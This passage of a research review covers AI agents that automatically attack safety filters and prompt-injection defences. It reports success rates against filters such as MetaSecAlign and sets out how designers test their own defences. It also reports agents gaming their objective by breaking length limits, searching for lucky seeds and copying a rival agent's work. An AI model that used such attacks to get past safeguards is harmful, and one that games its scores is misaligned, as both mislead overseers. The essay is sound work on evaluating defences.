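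The agents beat every published method they started from. On an open-weight safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of harmful requests that the agent hadn't seen, compared with 48% for the best existing method. On MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, an algorithm that the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. This test was fairly easy, though, because the attacker only had to make the model print one chosen word.

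Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, which they suspect was partly because an agent could test an idea only by running a whole attack. Access to the library of earlier work made a large difference. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. Publishing working attack code therefore helps future agents as well as other researchers.

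The researchers argue that a new defence should at least survive attacks of this kind, and that its robustness claims aren't credible otherwise. That seems right for white-box claims, but the standard is too broad for a defence meant to stop outsiders who can't see the model's weights, because these attacks need gradients.

Agents can also find weaknesses by reading code. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave coding assistants such as Claude Code the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, three defences against prompt injection. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Data Sentinel and MELON rely partly on secrets, which offer little protection if they appear in the published code.

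AI agents that can attack defences also make fixed tests weaker evidence that a filter stops unskilled attackers. People who could once only copy prompts from the internet can now ask an assistant to write an attack for the specific filter they want to bypass.

### Designers who attack their own defences

Designers once had little reason to spend weeks trying to break their own defences. Automated attacks greatly reduce the effort this takes, and several teams published such tests in 2026.

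He and colleagues (2026) designed *AttriGuard* to detect whether an agent is using a tool because of the user's request or because of untrusted text. They tested it by adapting the automated search that Nasr and colleagues had used against twelve defences, with up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The search rarely succeeded, so they raised the limit to 500 for one model to check that 200 hadn't been too low. They also read the search's records to make sure it was responding to the defence. In the attacks that worked, the attacker's goal looked like a natural part of the user's task, which makes such goals a good starting point for further attacks.

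The test has only 61 cases, so the true attack success rate could be nearly 5% even if no attack in the test succeeded. He et al. also ran the test with a stricter setting of the defence to give a larger safety margin, so it is worth checking that the figures for usefulness on ordinary tasks come from the same setting.

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) attacked their own detector with AutoDojo. They trained each version of the detector three or four times and reported how much the results varied, which helps readers tell a real improvement from luck. Two of the three also helped write AutoDojo, so another team should try a different attack.

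*RATION* (2026), which limits an agent's actions according to risk, gave attackers a description of the defence and up to 200 runs per task. It optimised these attacks against its own defence alone, then used them to compare that defence with others. The paper acknowledges that this may make the other defences look stronger than they are. Comparisons in defence papers more often favour the paper's own defence.

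An attack hand-written for RATION succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attack. As with Progent, this probably means only that the hand-written attack was weak.

In all these tests, the defence's designers chose the attacker and decided when to stop. Designers had also run their own adaptive attacks on most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020. Automation's main advantage may be that outsiders can cheaply repeat a designer's test with a stronger model or a larger budget.

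### What changes when a test costs a few dollars

Attacking all 1,652 candidate papers at $3.74 each would cost about $6,200 in model fees if all the code ran, so researchers would not need to skip even a defence that is 95% certain to fail.

Researchers could also attack whole cohorts of defences, including the ordinary variants of adversarial training that experts ignore. This would remove the bias from picking weak-looking targets and show how often the usual warning signs appear in defences that withstand attack.

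The cost of getting code to run doesn't fall in the same way. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and gives up on a paper after three hours, the failure costs $300, about 80 times as much as the most expensive agent's attack. The results with old TensorFlow code show that agents couldn't take over this work in early 2025, though better ones may. An agent can also rebuild a defence from its paper, but it might make the kind of mistake that Carlini made with stochastic activation pruning in 2018.

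The number of claims may grow as well. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which agents write new defence rules as new injection attacks appear. Such a defence keeps changing after its designers publish their results, so an attacker has to record which version failed. Sabre had only four versions, and they still caused confusion about what Carlini had refuted.

#### Deciding what counts as a break

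Agents could work on AutoAdvExBench without supervision because the field had already agreed on limits for how much an attack may change an image, and a program can check the resulting label. Most robustness claims about language-model agents need more preparation before they can be tested. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines separate success criteria for each defence. An attack on a web page counts as successful only if the agent takes the attacker's final action and the defence fails to stop it. The attacker knows how the defence works and what prompts it uses, but can't see its weights, and has up to ten rounds to improve the attack.

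*APEX* (2026) shows why someone has to read the claim closely. The defence turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, then checks each action against the list. The paper reports attack success rates of 0% on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth, and 0% under three adaptive attacks. Its threat model excludes some harmful outcomes. For example, if a user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who has written part of the thread may influence what the reply says. An attacking agent told only to "cause harm" might cause one of these excluded harms and report success without having broken the claim.

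A fair attack on APEX could target the assumptions in its proof. The proof assumes that the list of permitted actions matches what the user meant, and that a language model chooses correctly when several values fit a permitted action. An agent could search for requests where one of these assumptions fails, but someone would have to tell it to look for them.

#### Checking that the attacker kept to the rules

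Agents that optimise for a score may break rules or use shortcuts to raise it. In one *Claudini* run, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 attempts. It then exceeded the length limit on attack text, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attempt from its previous best answer. Its training score improved greatly, but the gains didn't carry over to new targets. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts by placing the desired output in the attack's starting text. This was allowed but didn't improve the algorithm. In a third, an agent found a rival using the same computers and tried to build on its solutions. The researchers stopped this run and restarted it from an earlier point.

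The researchers caught the false gains by testing every method on targets that the agents couldn't see. Anyone who uses an agent to attack an image defence should also run the final check where the agent can't access it. A short program can compare each altered image with the original and reject those outside the bound. The human attackers of Ensemble Everything Everywhere had left out this check, so it is useful for human attacks too.

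#### Interpreting a failed attack

A break proves the same thing whether a person or an agent finds it, but an agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) used agents to design attacks that reveal whether a model had seen a particular record in training, and 15–20% of the designs couldn't be run. If a log records only "attack failed", readers might not be able to tell that an attack never ran.

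The strength of the evidence from an agent's failed attack depends on the agent's record against other defences. Suppose 90 of 100 defences are weak and an agent breaks 37 of them. Of the 63 that survive, 53 are still weak, so survival raises a defence's chance of being sound only from 10% to 16%. If a better agent breaks 80 of the weak defences, 10 of the 20 survivors are sound, which raises the chance to 50%. Those 20 would be good targets for an expert because the outcome is so uncertain.

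The choice of attack can matter as much as the number of attempts. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four other automated attacks the same number of attempts. Against the filter DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time and the best of the other four 5.7%. A designer who had used only one of those four could truthfully have reported that DataFilter stopped at least 94% of adaptive attacks.

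Results on the newest models vary even more. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested hand-written adaptive attacks on models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nasr and colleagues' search had succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini under the same condition. The two teams used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the hand-written attacks were weak. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that finding strong attacks on leading models remains a challenge for the whole field.

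Before attacking a defence, it helps to decide what a failed attack would mean. Narisetty and colleagues did this for defences that check an agent's actions. Their protocol gives the attacker full knowledge of the rules and lists routes to try, such as forging the record of where data came from or persuading the user to approve a bad action. They would count near-zero attack success as evidence of progress only if the attack was strong and optimised. A researcher could also adapt Zimmermann and colleagues' test by planting a weakness in the defence and checking that the attacking agent finds it. If it doesn't, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

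### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

The 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" no longer holds as a general statement, because a group of language-model agents met the AutoAdvExBench threshold on 37% of real defences in 2025. Tramèr and colleagues were right that each defence needs its own tuning. AutoAttack doesn't attempt this tuning and the automated search of 2021 could do it only in part, but agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

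In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that inventing a new kind of attack was out of reach for fully automated methods, and the agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined existing ideas. But attackers seldom need a new kind of attack. Existing techniques were enough to break all thirteen defences in 2020, so an agent that applied them reliably could test a large share of published claims. Some defences may fail only to a new kind of attack, and none of these studies shows an agent inventing one.
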